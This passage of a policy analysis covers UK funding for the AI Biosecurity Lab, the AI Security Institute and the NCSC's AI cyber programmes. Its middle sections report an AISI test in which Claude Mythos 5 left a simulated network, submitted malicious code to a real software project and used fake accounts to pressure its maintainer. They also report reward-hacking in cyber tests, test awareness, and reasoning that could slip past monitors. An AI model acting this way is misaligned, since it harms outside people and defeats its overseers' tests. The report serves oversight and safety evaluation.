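The access that comes with the credits may be worth more to AIBL than the credits themselves, because the lab could not simply buy it. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. The company designed it to reason better in fields such as biochemistry and genomics, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind* describes how scientists can use the model to view genetic sequences and protein structures side by side, estimate how a mutation would change a protein, and plan experiments or work out why they failed.

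OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May, according to R&D World. The programme pays for vetted outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI also opened the model to selected US and allied government agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine coalition CEPI among the early users. Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, is studying whether AI can help its scientists choose better vaccine and treatment candidates. CEPI has access for its work on epidemics, including the Ebola outbreak.

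The programme accepts qualified applicants worldwide, including non-profits, so AIBL could probably have applied without a special agreement. The British deal adds £100 million in compute and credits. It may also cover models besides GPT-Rosalind, since the Cabinet Office referred to OpenAI's "most capable relevant models".

Vetting is necessary because the safeguards that companies build into their public models to prevent biological misuse also block some defensive work. For example, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, another early user, screens orders for synthetic DNA. Ordinary screening compares an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, but Fourth Eon looks at what the sequence would do, so that it can also catch new designs. To do this with an AI model, it has to give the model suspicious sequences and ask whether they are harmful. A public model's safeguards may well block that question,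 because an attacker could ask it to check a design.

Vaccine research raises the same problem as cyber security. A researcher who wants a vaccine to keep working needs to know which mutations would let a virus escape it, but this knowledge could also help someone make a more dangerous virus. The company cannot tell from a request alone who is asking, so it vets the organisation and its plans, then gives named users a version of the model that refuses less.

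Testing needs similar exceptions. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its bioweapons-planning trials because refusals would have hidden how much help the model could give. AIBL works on biological risks that AI makes worse, so it may need to run such tests as well as design medicines.

Companies attach conditions to this access. OpenAI requires user controls and monitoring, and can narrow or withdraw access. Its action plan also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The exclusion makes sense, but its definition comes from a US executive order, or from whatever US framework replaces it. If OpenAI applies the same terms to AIBL, a change in US policy could alter which experiments a British lab may plan with the model.

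American rules can also delay access or cut it off. In the summer of 2026, export controls required Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from foreign nationals until the American government lifted the controls. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1, at first only to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The Cabinet Office's announcement does not say which of Anthropic's models the lab will receive, or how soon after release. In an outbreak, a delay of several months could matter more than how many credits the lab has.

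### Can the lab be independent of its suppliers?

AIBL will depend on companies whose products add to the risk it is meant to reduce. OpenAI has treated its leading models as highly capable in biology since July 2025, a classification that triggers stronger safeguards under its safety policy. Anthropic took a similar precaution two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. Both companies can now cite the lab as evidence that they support biodefence.

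The risk of open interference is probably small. It is more plausible that the lab would be slow to publish a finding that embarrasses a supplier, such as evidence that a model gives dangerous answers when a user phrases a question in a certain way. Nobody at the company would need to complain, because the lab's managers would know that the company could withdraw access and that finding a replacement would disrupt their research.

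Free credits can also influence what the lab works on. Managers will tend to choose a project that runs mostly on free AI over one that spends scarce cash on wastewater samples, even when more samples would detect an outbreak sooner. After a few years, the lab's software and habits may fit one company's models so closely that the lab has to keep paying for them when the credits run out. Companies often give credits to new customers for this reason.

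The best defence of the arrangement is that the lab has no real alternative. Only a few companies make frontier models, and a biodefence lab that refused to use them would fall behind attackers who used them. AIBL also doesn't regulate its suppliers, and AISI is responsible for testing their models for the government. It would be a scandal for a regulator to take £200 million in services from companies it supervised, but AIBL is a research lab, much like a hospital that accepts donated equipment. It is also somewhat fair to ask companies that profit from a risky technology to help pay for the defences.

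This defence is mostly convincing. Its weakest point is the claim that nobody else has the models. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and the lab could run them on its own computers, where no supplier could switch them off. For many tasks, such as sorting alarms from a sequencing network, a model half a year behind the frontier may be good enough. Having several suppliers also helps. If OpenAI withdrew access and AIBL had built its software to allow switching, it could move much of the work to Claude or, if Google DeepMind follows through, to Gemini.

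The lab will also advise the medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines, and ministers will probably ask its scientists about future laws on AI and biology. When giving such advice, the lab should disclose what it receives from each company. It could also keep cash in reserve to buy models, and occasionally run its important systems on a second supplier's model to check that they still work.

The government has its own ties to these companies. Anthropic is helping to build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, after the former science and technology department selected it. If AIBL fell out with Anthropic, ministers would have interests besides biosecurity to consider. This is one argument for the lab's independence from government, although independence will not help much if the lab depends too heavily on a supplier to risk losing it.

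### Publication, data and exclusivity

Contracts could settle many of these worries, but the Cabinet Office and the Treasury announced the lab without setting out terms on publication, data or the ownership of inventions.

AIBL has four partners and plans to work with other AI companies in Britain and abroad, so no partner appears to have an exclusive claim on the lab. The partners are also free to help others, as OpenAI's programme and the sale of EDEN through Claude show.

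OpenAI's action plan promises to share general findings and lessons in the company's own publications where this would not help someone cause harm. It is not public whether any of the four companies can review, delay or block a paper by the lab's scientists. A short review to remove dangerous details or trade secrets would be normal, but a right to stop the lab from reporting a model's failures would undermine the lab's independence.

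Data may be the most sensitive issue, because the lab could process samples from NHS patients, and its queries to a model could reveal which pathogens it cannot yet detect. OpenAI promises "strong data protections" in its access route for governments. But AIBL will join through Rosalind Biodefense, which is for outside developers, and may not qualify for the government terms because it is an independent non-profit. The public does not know how long the companies may keep the lab's queries, which staff can read them, or whether the companies can train new models on them.

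Ownership will matter as soon as the lab has a promising medicine. Basecamp Research raised $140 million in September to train new EDEN models and move its own AI-designed treatments towards clinical trials (Basecamp Research, 2026). If it designed an antibiotic with AIBL, both could reasonably claim a share. A company with full rights might shelve a treatment for a rare disease. The lab could prevent this by keeping the right to license it to another manufacturer in an emergency.

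## The AI Security Institute's additional £120 million

The £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) equals half of what the institute was already due to receive over the four years to 2029/30. It can pay for more researchers, more computing power and safer test systems. AISI clearly needs safer test systems, because in July 2026 a model it was testing tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. The money cannot secure access to new models, which depends on the companies that make them and on the American government.

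### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, when the British state had almost nobody who could test a modern AI model. In June of that year it had one AI researcher, according to a later AISI progress report. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit on AI safety. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could make good AI policy only if they understood the technology better.

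Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the institute its present name in February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reported that the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Much of this work predated the new name. The founding document covered security as well as safety, and by 2024 AISI was testing models for help with cyber attacks and for chemical and biological misuse. A bigger administrative change came in July 2026, when the institute moved to the Cabinet Office from the science department, where it had been since 2023.

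AISI's staff grew quickly. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* reported two dozen researchers in early 2024, and by May that year the institute had more than 30. In his speech of 12 October 2026, Narayan said it had over a hundred technical experts. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, but it is still small compared with the companies whose models it tests.

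### The budget before and after

Before October, AISI's budget was due to fall slightly. DSIT (2025), the former science department, planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, or £240 million over those four years. According to a footnote in the plan, this was enough to maintain current operations. The annual budget would have fallen by 9 per cent in cash terms, and inflation would have reduced its value further. At 2 per cent annual inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

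HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million without saying over what period it would be spent, so the yearly increase could be from 50 to 100 per cent of the existing budget.

| Period the £120m covers | Extra per year | AISI's total per year | Rise on £60m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, from 2027/28 | £60m | £120m | 100% |
| Three years, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40m | £100m | 67% |
| Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30m | £90m | 50% |

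Three years is the most likely of these, because it would end with the existing settlement and the first year of a four-year period was already more than half over when Healey spoke. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between years, so even a published schedule would be approximate.

The old budget works out at up to £600,000 a year for each technical expert. Only part of that can be salary, and the rest must cover computing, other staff and outside research. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Partners' contributions had by then brought the project's total funding to £27 million. If spending per expert stayed the same, an extra £40 million a year would support 60 or 70 more experts. The real number will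 probably be lower, because testing each new generation of models takes more computing power.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, may relieve some of that pressure. In October 2026 it pledged $250 million (about £185 million) in compute for British AI safety research. That is about 50% more than the Treasury's £120 million, but, like the model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab, it is not cash. Researchers can use the compute to run open-weight models, train small models or repeat an experiment hundreds of times. However, Nvidia cannot give anyone access to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which AISI most needs to examine.

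### How AISI tests a model

In an early account of its methods, AISI said it concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the best available. For a test before release, the developer gives the institute access to a model it is still working on, so the version AISI receives may differ from the one the public later gets. For instance, after AISI published its first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version that did better at cyber tasks.

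Testers usually ask for some of the model's safety filters to be turned off, because refusals would hide what it can do. Other staff test the filters separately by trying to get round them.

The tests run on Inspect, software that AISI built and released free to the public in May 2024. Inspect gives the model a task and tools such as a command line, then scores the result. Simple tasks have a single right answer. In longer ones, such as an attack on a simulated company network, the model earns credit for each step it completes. In June 2026 AISI also released an Engineering Playbook that describes how it runs evaluations on a large scale.

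A model's score depends heavily on how much computing testers allow. An agent that may read and write only a limited amount of text has to stop early, so a low limit can make a capable model look weak. Each task also needs several attempts, because a model that fails once may succeed the next time. Staff then read the transcripts of what the model did, because models sometimes reach the answer in a way the designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported such cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

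The test areas have stayed fairly stable. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, which includes persuasion. AISI publishes papers, blog posts and software, and tells developers directly about weaknesses. It does not publish everything it finds. For example, it has not released the numbers behind its laboratory studies of novices.

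### Findings from 2026

AISI's most widely applicable result of the year concerns how fast AI is improving at cyber attacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

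In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase each year. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above the faster trend.

They were so far above it that the test could no longer measure them properly. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on computing. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, although the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out. METR found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software tasks in general.

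AISI also ran the models on two of its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model starts with a foothold. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on the first network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed the second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending either network, so these results are weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-run bank. They are more worrying for Britain's many organisations with weak defences.

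The institute's work on biology is more directly useful to the AI Biosecurity Lab. On 26 October, two days after the Treasury's announcement, AISI published a study of protein models whose developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving it out removed the risky abilities without much damage to the useful ones. But someone who downloads such a model may be able to restore the risky abilities with further training, so filtering the data makes misuse of downloadable models harder but doesn't reliably prevent it.

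### Technical standards

The Treasury wants part of the £120 million to go on "developing technical standards to ensure risks are mitigated". AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It plans instead to work with companies and other governments on best practice, which could later inform formal standards. Burnham had promised the work in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September.

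These standards would cover how companies build AI as well as how they release it. AISI's reason is that risks now appear during development, when a company may already be using a powerful model internally. A test just before public launch would come too late to catch them.

One likely subject is monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines a system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A standard might specify which of an agent's actions a company has to record, or when a person has to review them. AISI acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new, with limits that are not well understood, and that some of the most useful could stop working as AI develops. A detailed standard written now could soon be out of date.

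Work on testing methods is further along. A network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Cabinet Office has also promised support for AI verification, meaning ways to check whether a company's claims about how it developed and tested a system are true. This could be the most valuable part, because AISI cannot be present for every test a company runs, and outsiders currently mostly have to take the results on trust.

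Public bodies can require voluntary standards in contracts, and Parliament can later write them into law. Until then, a company can ignore a standard it finds too expensive.

### Access to new models

AISI has no legal right to see a model before its release, and it describes its work on the security of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as voluntary collaboration. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and an agreement with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities. Companies that take part learn about weaknesses in time to fix them and can tell customers that a government has examined the product. But a company can withdraw, delay access or allow too little time for a thorough test.

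The kind of access AISI gets matters as much as when it gets it. For its autumn experiments, AISI could read the full reasoning of every model it examined (the text a model writes while working out what to do) and could run the models without their cyber filters. Ordinary customers are not guaranteed either. Without the reasoning, AISI could have seen what the models did but known much less about why.

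AISI's access to new models depends on the American government as well as on willing companies. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models, Muncaster reported, and eWeek reported that Anthropic had kept its latest Claude model from British testing before release. AISI kept some access, and on 28 September it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But testing after release cannot prevent a dangerous model from reaching the public.

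Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was again evaluating the latest models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office credited work with the developers and the American government but did not describe the terms, so it is unclear whether Britain has a lasting agreement or permission for one generation of models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American, and having the researchers in Britain does not give the country control over Argon.

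Part of the gap in British testing that summer came from AISI's own decision to stop some tests after the July incident. Most of that work resumed only at the end of September.

More money could indirectly improve AISI's access to models. If AISI finds flaws that the companies' own staff miss, the companies have a stronger reason to give it access, and the US government may see more value in sharing. The institute can also test open-weight models without permission, as it did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a joint evaluation with its American counterpart. But those models are several months behind the frontier, so testing them is a poor substitute for early access to the best ones.

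### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the transfers came from a routine test in which AI agents had to solve a cyber security challenge. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of them an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

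Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was among the other models' 79 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that AISI had catalogued 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Mythos 5 went outside the simulation and submitted a malicious change to an unrelated software project. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm had resulted.

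AISI acknowledged that it had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. Anthropic called its model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny, and did not blame the test.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the exercise, which could excuse the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They condensed the record of the original run, up to just before the attack, into a summary, as agents normally do during long tasks. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and had Mythos 5 continue from there in a simulation with no internet connection. They separately asked the model whether an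 attack would harm anyone.

With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. The excuse therefore explains little, because Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked but did not reliably act on that knowledge while working on a hard task.

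The researchers describe the pattern as "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. In one example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 gave weak reasons like this more often than any other model in the comparison, and the clearly invalid ones all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

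Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic. When models attacked, they considered possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

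The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, which did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think test awareness may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to mean much. Test awareness threatens much of AISI's work because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

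### What has to change in testing

The incident weakens a common reason for ignoring bad behaviour in a simulation, that the model knew nobody would get hurt. Mythos 5 gave the same reason when real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated. They also built an evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios and used it to test eight recent models for unauthorised attacks of this kind. AISI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

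Asking a model directly is not enough either, because it can give the right answer and then do the opposite. Software that monitors a model's reasoning may also miss an attack if the reasoning presents it as a harmless exercise. After a different incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

The safest approach is to build test systems that a model cannot get out of, however it behaves. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made with help from the National Cyber Security Centre: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them. The monitoring would probably have made the greatest difference in July, when staff learned of the problem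 from data leaving the network rather than from watching the agents.

AISI should arguably have acted sooner. It had published its finding about cheating in cyber tests only a week before the incident, and agents that look for unintended ways to complete a task are a foreseeable danger on an open network. But other testers made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests run by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

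A model tested in a closed system may appear less capable than it is because it cannot look anything up. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. A convincing imitation of the internet would partly solve this problem, but skilled engineers would have to build it and keep improving it as models get better at recognising fakes. Live monitoring also needs staff and computing power for as long as a test runs. Some of the £120 million will therefore go on running existing kinds of tests safely, which leaves less for new ones. AISI has given the July transcripts to METR for an independent review, which may show whether the changes made so far are sufficient.

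## The National Cyber Shield, the NERV Centre and the Manchester centre

The £130 million for cyber defence will mainly help Britain find weaknesses in its computer systems faster, which AI was already making easier in 2026. Repairing them is slower because it depends on each system's owner and how many staff the owner can spare. The government has explained much less about how it will speed up repairs.

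### How the £130 million divides

HM Treasury put £60 million into the National Cyber Shield, for cyber defence by AI agents, and £70 million into the NERV Centre, for finding vulnerabilities. The Shield's £60 million includes the £25 million challenge fund, which leaves £35 million to build the Shield and plan a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which operators could try these AI agents.

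£35 million is not much for a national system, at £7 million a year over five years. GCHQ wants the capability to be operational within five years of May 2026 and to protect energy, water, health care, transport and financial services, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, described the £60 million as money for the Shield's first phase, so ministers will probably have to find more later. Martin also placed the NERV Centre at the NCSC, which the Treasury's entry had not specified.

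The whole £130 million goes to the Shield and the NERV Centre. It does not include the NCSC's AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester, which Stan listed separately, with no amount. That centre is easy to confuse with a research centre that GCHQ and local universities launched in November, but nothing published so far connects the two. The research centre will study how people and AI can work together, according to the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*.

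### How an AI agent defends a network

Security Minister Dan Jarvis said in April that the government was "laying the groundwork" for a national cyber shield, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The NCSC followed with a technical roadmap on 7 July. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*, reported that the plan is based on "red" agents, which look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents, which defend the network. At first the agents will only identify flaws and threats. Automated repair will come later, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site.

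Suppose someone logs in to a water company's office network at 2 a.m. with an employee's stolen password and starts copying files. A blue agent that watches the network detects an unusual log-in followed by heavy copying. To diagnose the problem, it checks where the connection came from, whether the employee has ever worked at that hour and whether other accounts are behaving the same way. It then proposes locking the account, or locks it if the company has given it permission.

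Human approval slows the response, but the delay depends mostly on whether anyone is awake to approve each step. The times in the table are invented. The agent takes one minute to notice the log-in, four to diagnose it and one to lock the account, while a person on duty takes 15 minutes to read and approve a step.

| Arrangement | Time until the account is locked |
|---|---|
| No approval | 6 minutes |
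| One approval, just before the agent acts | 21 minutes |
| Approval at all three steps | 51 minutes |
| One approval, but nobody is on duty until 8 a.m. | 6 hours 16 minutes |

Over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second, a thief can copy about 11 gigabytes in 15 minutes. That loss matters, but it is far smaller than the loss over six hours. A large bank with staff on duty all night can keep a person in charge of the final step. A small water company probably can't, so it has more to gain from letting the agent act alone, but it also has fewer experts to notice the agent's mistakes.

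Human approval also becomes a weaker safeguard when too much of it is required, because someone who has to approve 200 actions in a shift will soon stop reading them. A sensible compromise would let the agent take small, reversible steps, such as locking an office account for an hour, and require a person's agreement before it acts on a pump or a patient's monitor. Requiring approval for software repairs adds relatively little delay, because testing a repair usually takes hours or days anyway.

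The NCSC plans to leave these choices to each organisation. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reported that agents will run under the control and authority of individual organisations, even in national operations. The NCSC wants AI that is reliable and explainable enough for system owners to authorise significant changes in real time. This avoids giving one government body the power to switch off machines across the country, but the Shield's speed will depend on what each owner allows.

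Agents in different organisations will also need to identify and trust one another. If an agent at one hospital detects an attack from a certain address, agents elsewhere could block that address within seconds. But an attacker who impersonated a trusted agent could use the same channel to make thousands of networks block a legitimate service. The agents must also stay within their limits, which Claude Mythos 5 failed to do in the AI Security Institute's test in July.

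The NCSC acknowledged "significant delivery challenges", according to Muncaster (2026) in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, and FutureScot, a Scottish technology news site, reported that some of the capabilities need further research. In the meantime, defenders can use AI in less risky ways. Besides automated response, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists strengthening systems before an attack and investigating threats, neither of which requires an agent to change a live system by itself.

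### What the regulatory sandbox would let operators try

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets companies try something new on real systems or customers, for a limited time and under supervision. The proposed sandbox would be for agentic security tools in critical national infrastructure, the public sector and industry. The Treasury has so far promised only "scoping", which means working out what the sandbox should cover.

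Without a sandbox, operators have good reasons to hold back. A power company whose agent wrongly disconnects a substation will have to answer to its customers and its regulator, and it cannot be sure how the regulator will judge a decision that no employee made. In a sandbox, the company and the regulator could agree beforehand which actions the agent may take, what records the company keeps and who is responsible for a mistake.

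A water company might start by letting the agent recommend actions while staff make every change. After some months, the company could compare the agent's recommendations with what its staff did, and then let the agent lock office accounts. It would give the agent control of pumps and valves last, if at all.

These trials have to be long to prove much. If an agent makes 300 correct decisions in a row, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, an agent that makes 50 decisions a day gets one wrong every other day on average. That may be acceptable for office accounts but not for a treatment works. The companies that volunteer will probably be better run than most, so the results may overstate how well the agents would work in organisations with old equipment and few specialists.

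### How a national exposure centre could work

The government has not described the NERV Centre's methods in detail. Any service of this kind has to do roughly five things:

1. List the systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Software tries to connect to each address in a range and records what answers.
2. Match them to flaws. Many servers reveal which program they run and which version, and the centre can compare this with lists of known vulnerabilities. When someone finds a new flaw, it can search the records it already has.
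3. Rank the results. A flaw that criminals are already exploiting in a hospital's log-in page should come before a theoretical one on a car park's website.
4. Notify the owners and tell them what to do.
5. Scan again to see whether the owners have made the repair.

New Zealand's NCSC also tells organisations to begin by identifying their systems and which of them can be reached from the internet. Many organisations don't know. A company may have forgotten a server that a contractor set up for one project years ago, so no one installs security updates on it.

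Each step can go wrong. Some suppliers repair a flaw without changing the version number, so the scanner raises a false alarm. An internet address often belongs to a hosting company, not the business using it, which makes the right person hard to find. The Computer Misuse Act also limits how far a scanner can go, because it makes breaking into a computer without permission a crime, even to show that a break-in is possible. The government is expected to propose reforms to the Act next year, but Martin reported fears that they would still not protect security researchers.

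AI could help most with matching and ranking. A model can read the published code of a widely used program, find a previously unknown flaw, and then check the centre's records to see who uses the program. It could also estimate how an attacker might combine two minor flaws into a serious one. But scanning from outside reveals little about private networks, where an intruder with a stolen password may do most of the damage. The centre would need the owner's permission to look inside those networks.

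### What is new

Britain already has several services that look for exposed systems or warn their owners. A critic quoted by Lagonsin pointed out that national scanning exists under Active Cyber Defence, the NCSC's programme of free protective services.

| Service | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability Monitoring Service | About 6,000 public bodies | Scans their internet-facing systems continuously, alerts owners and times the repairs |
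| NCSC Early Warning | British organisations, free of charge | Sends notices of malicious activity |
| NERV Centre (planned) | Critical infrastructure and the wider economy | Will use AI tools to find vulnerabilities |
| National Cyber Shield (planned) | Government and critical infrastructure | Will use agents to find weaknesses and later to fix them |

The Vulnerability Monitoring Service is the closest model for the NERV Centre. It uses commercial scanners and its own tools, according to the UK government's notes on its results. The NCSC's Early Warning service mostly helps at a later stage, since the malicious activity it reports may mean an attacker has already got in.

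The NERV Centre will therefore be new mainly in extending this work to private companies and in using AI tools that may find flaws ordinary scanners miss. Including private companies greatly increases the scale of the work, since Britain has more than five million of them, most of them tiny, and they are not obliged to act on NCSC warnings. The centre will probably have to concentrate on essential services and on software that many businesses share.

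It is unclear how the NERV Centre will divide the work with the Shield. In July, ITPro reported that the NCSC's plans for the Shield included automatically monitoring critical British internet addresses for exposed vulnerabilities and analysing combined data to measure the country's exposure. Both tasks would also suit the NERV Centre. One team could do the scanning for both programmes, but if each builds its own scanner, system owners may receive two lists of the same flaws in different orders.

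### Why faster discovery can overload repair

Finding a vulnerability used to take weeks and can now take minutes, as SecurityWeek reported in July. Repairing one hasn't sped up nearly as much, because someone has to understand the flaw, obtain or write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, and often restart a system that people are using.

Take an organisation that can fix 40 flaws a month. Before AI, it learns of 30 a month and keeps up easily. New tools then raise this to 90. If d is the number of flaws discovered each month, r the number repaired and t the number of months, then

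backlog = (d − r) × t

After a year, the organisation has (90 − 40) × 12 = 600 unrepaired flaws, even though it has worked at full capacity. If it repairs flaws in the order they arrived, it takes 15 months to reach a new one.

Suppose that after this year the tools have found most of the old flaws, and discovery falls back to 30 a month. The organisation can then repair only ten more flaws a month than it discovers, so clearing the backlog takes another five years. Doubling its repair capacity would clear it much sooner.

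| Situation | Found per month | Repair capacity per month | Backlog after a year | Time to clear it once discovery falls to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 40 | 0 | None |
| AI discovery, same staff | 90 | 40 | 600 | 5 years |
| AI discovery, twice the capacity | 90 | 80 | 120 | About 10 weeks |

Ranking flaws well is the cheapest remedy. If one flaw in ten is serious, the organisation receives nine serious flaws a month and can repair all of them first. But if the ranking wrongly puts a fifth of them among the minor ones, about 22 serious flaws would join the ordinary queue over the year, and about 13 would still be open at the end.

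An unrepaired flaw also becomes more dangerous once many people know about it. A national list of every flaw British companies have not yet repaired would be very valuable to a hostile state, so the NERV Centre will need strong security.

The organisation is still better off knowing about the flaws, because they exist whether or not anyone reports them, and attackers have similar tools. Even with a long backlog, the owner can put a vulnerable system behind an extra log-in or take it off the internet, which can be quicker than repairing it. But the example suggests that money for discovery is worth much more if money for repair comes with it. Most of the cost of repair falls on the owners. Jarvis told the CYBERUK conference in April that no government can substitute for the decisions each organisation has to make, according to the text published by the UK government (2026).

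### Whether repair kept pace in 2026

The best figure is still from the Vulnerability Monitoring Service, under which the repair time for some of the most serious weaknesses in public bodies' systems fell from 50 days to eight, according to Computing's *Government launches new cyber monitoring service as fix times cut by 84%*. This is good evidence that owners repair flaws faster when someone reports them and keeps checking, as the NERV Centre would do on a larger scale.

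The service scans only public bodies' internet-facing systems, so the improvement doesn't cover private companies or internal networks. The government starts counting when it notifies the owner, so the figure also excludes the time before an alert. An average of eight days for serious flaws could hide a growing backlog of minor ones if staff are setting those aside. Eight days was also too slow for the PHP flaws in October.

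Elsewhere the evidence is mainly warnings. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, from about May, told organisations to expect a wave of repairs for decades of "technical debt", the backlog left by putting off maintenance. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and said that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed. In December its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* extended the warning to all organisations. None of these warnings measures how fast companies make repairs. The NCSC has reason to sound urgent because its job is to prevent attacks, but it also sees incidents that companies never publicise.

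On this evidence, repair has become faster in the part of the public sector that the government monitors, and has probably fallen behind in much of the rest of the economy. Old systems are the hardest problem to solve. Lagonsin's critic said that outdated technology and systems that their owners don't know about limit what the Shield can repair. If the supplier of a hospital scanner has gone out of business, no one may be left to write a repair, even if AI finds the flaw quickly.

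### Delivery up to December 2026

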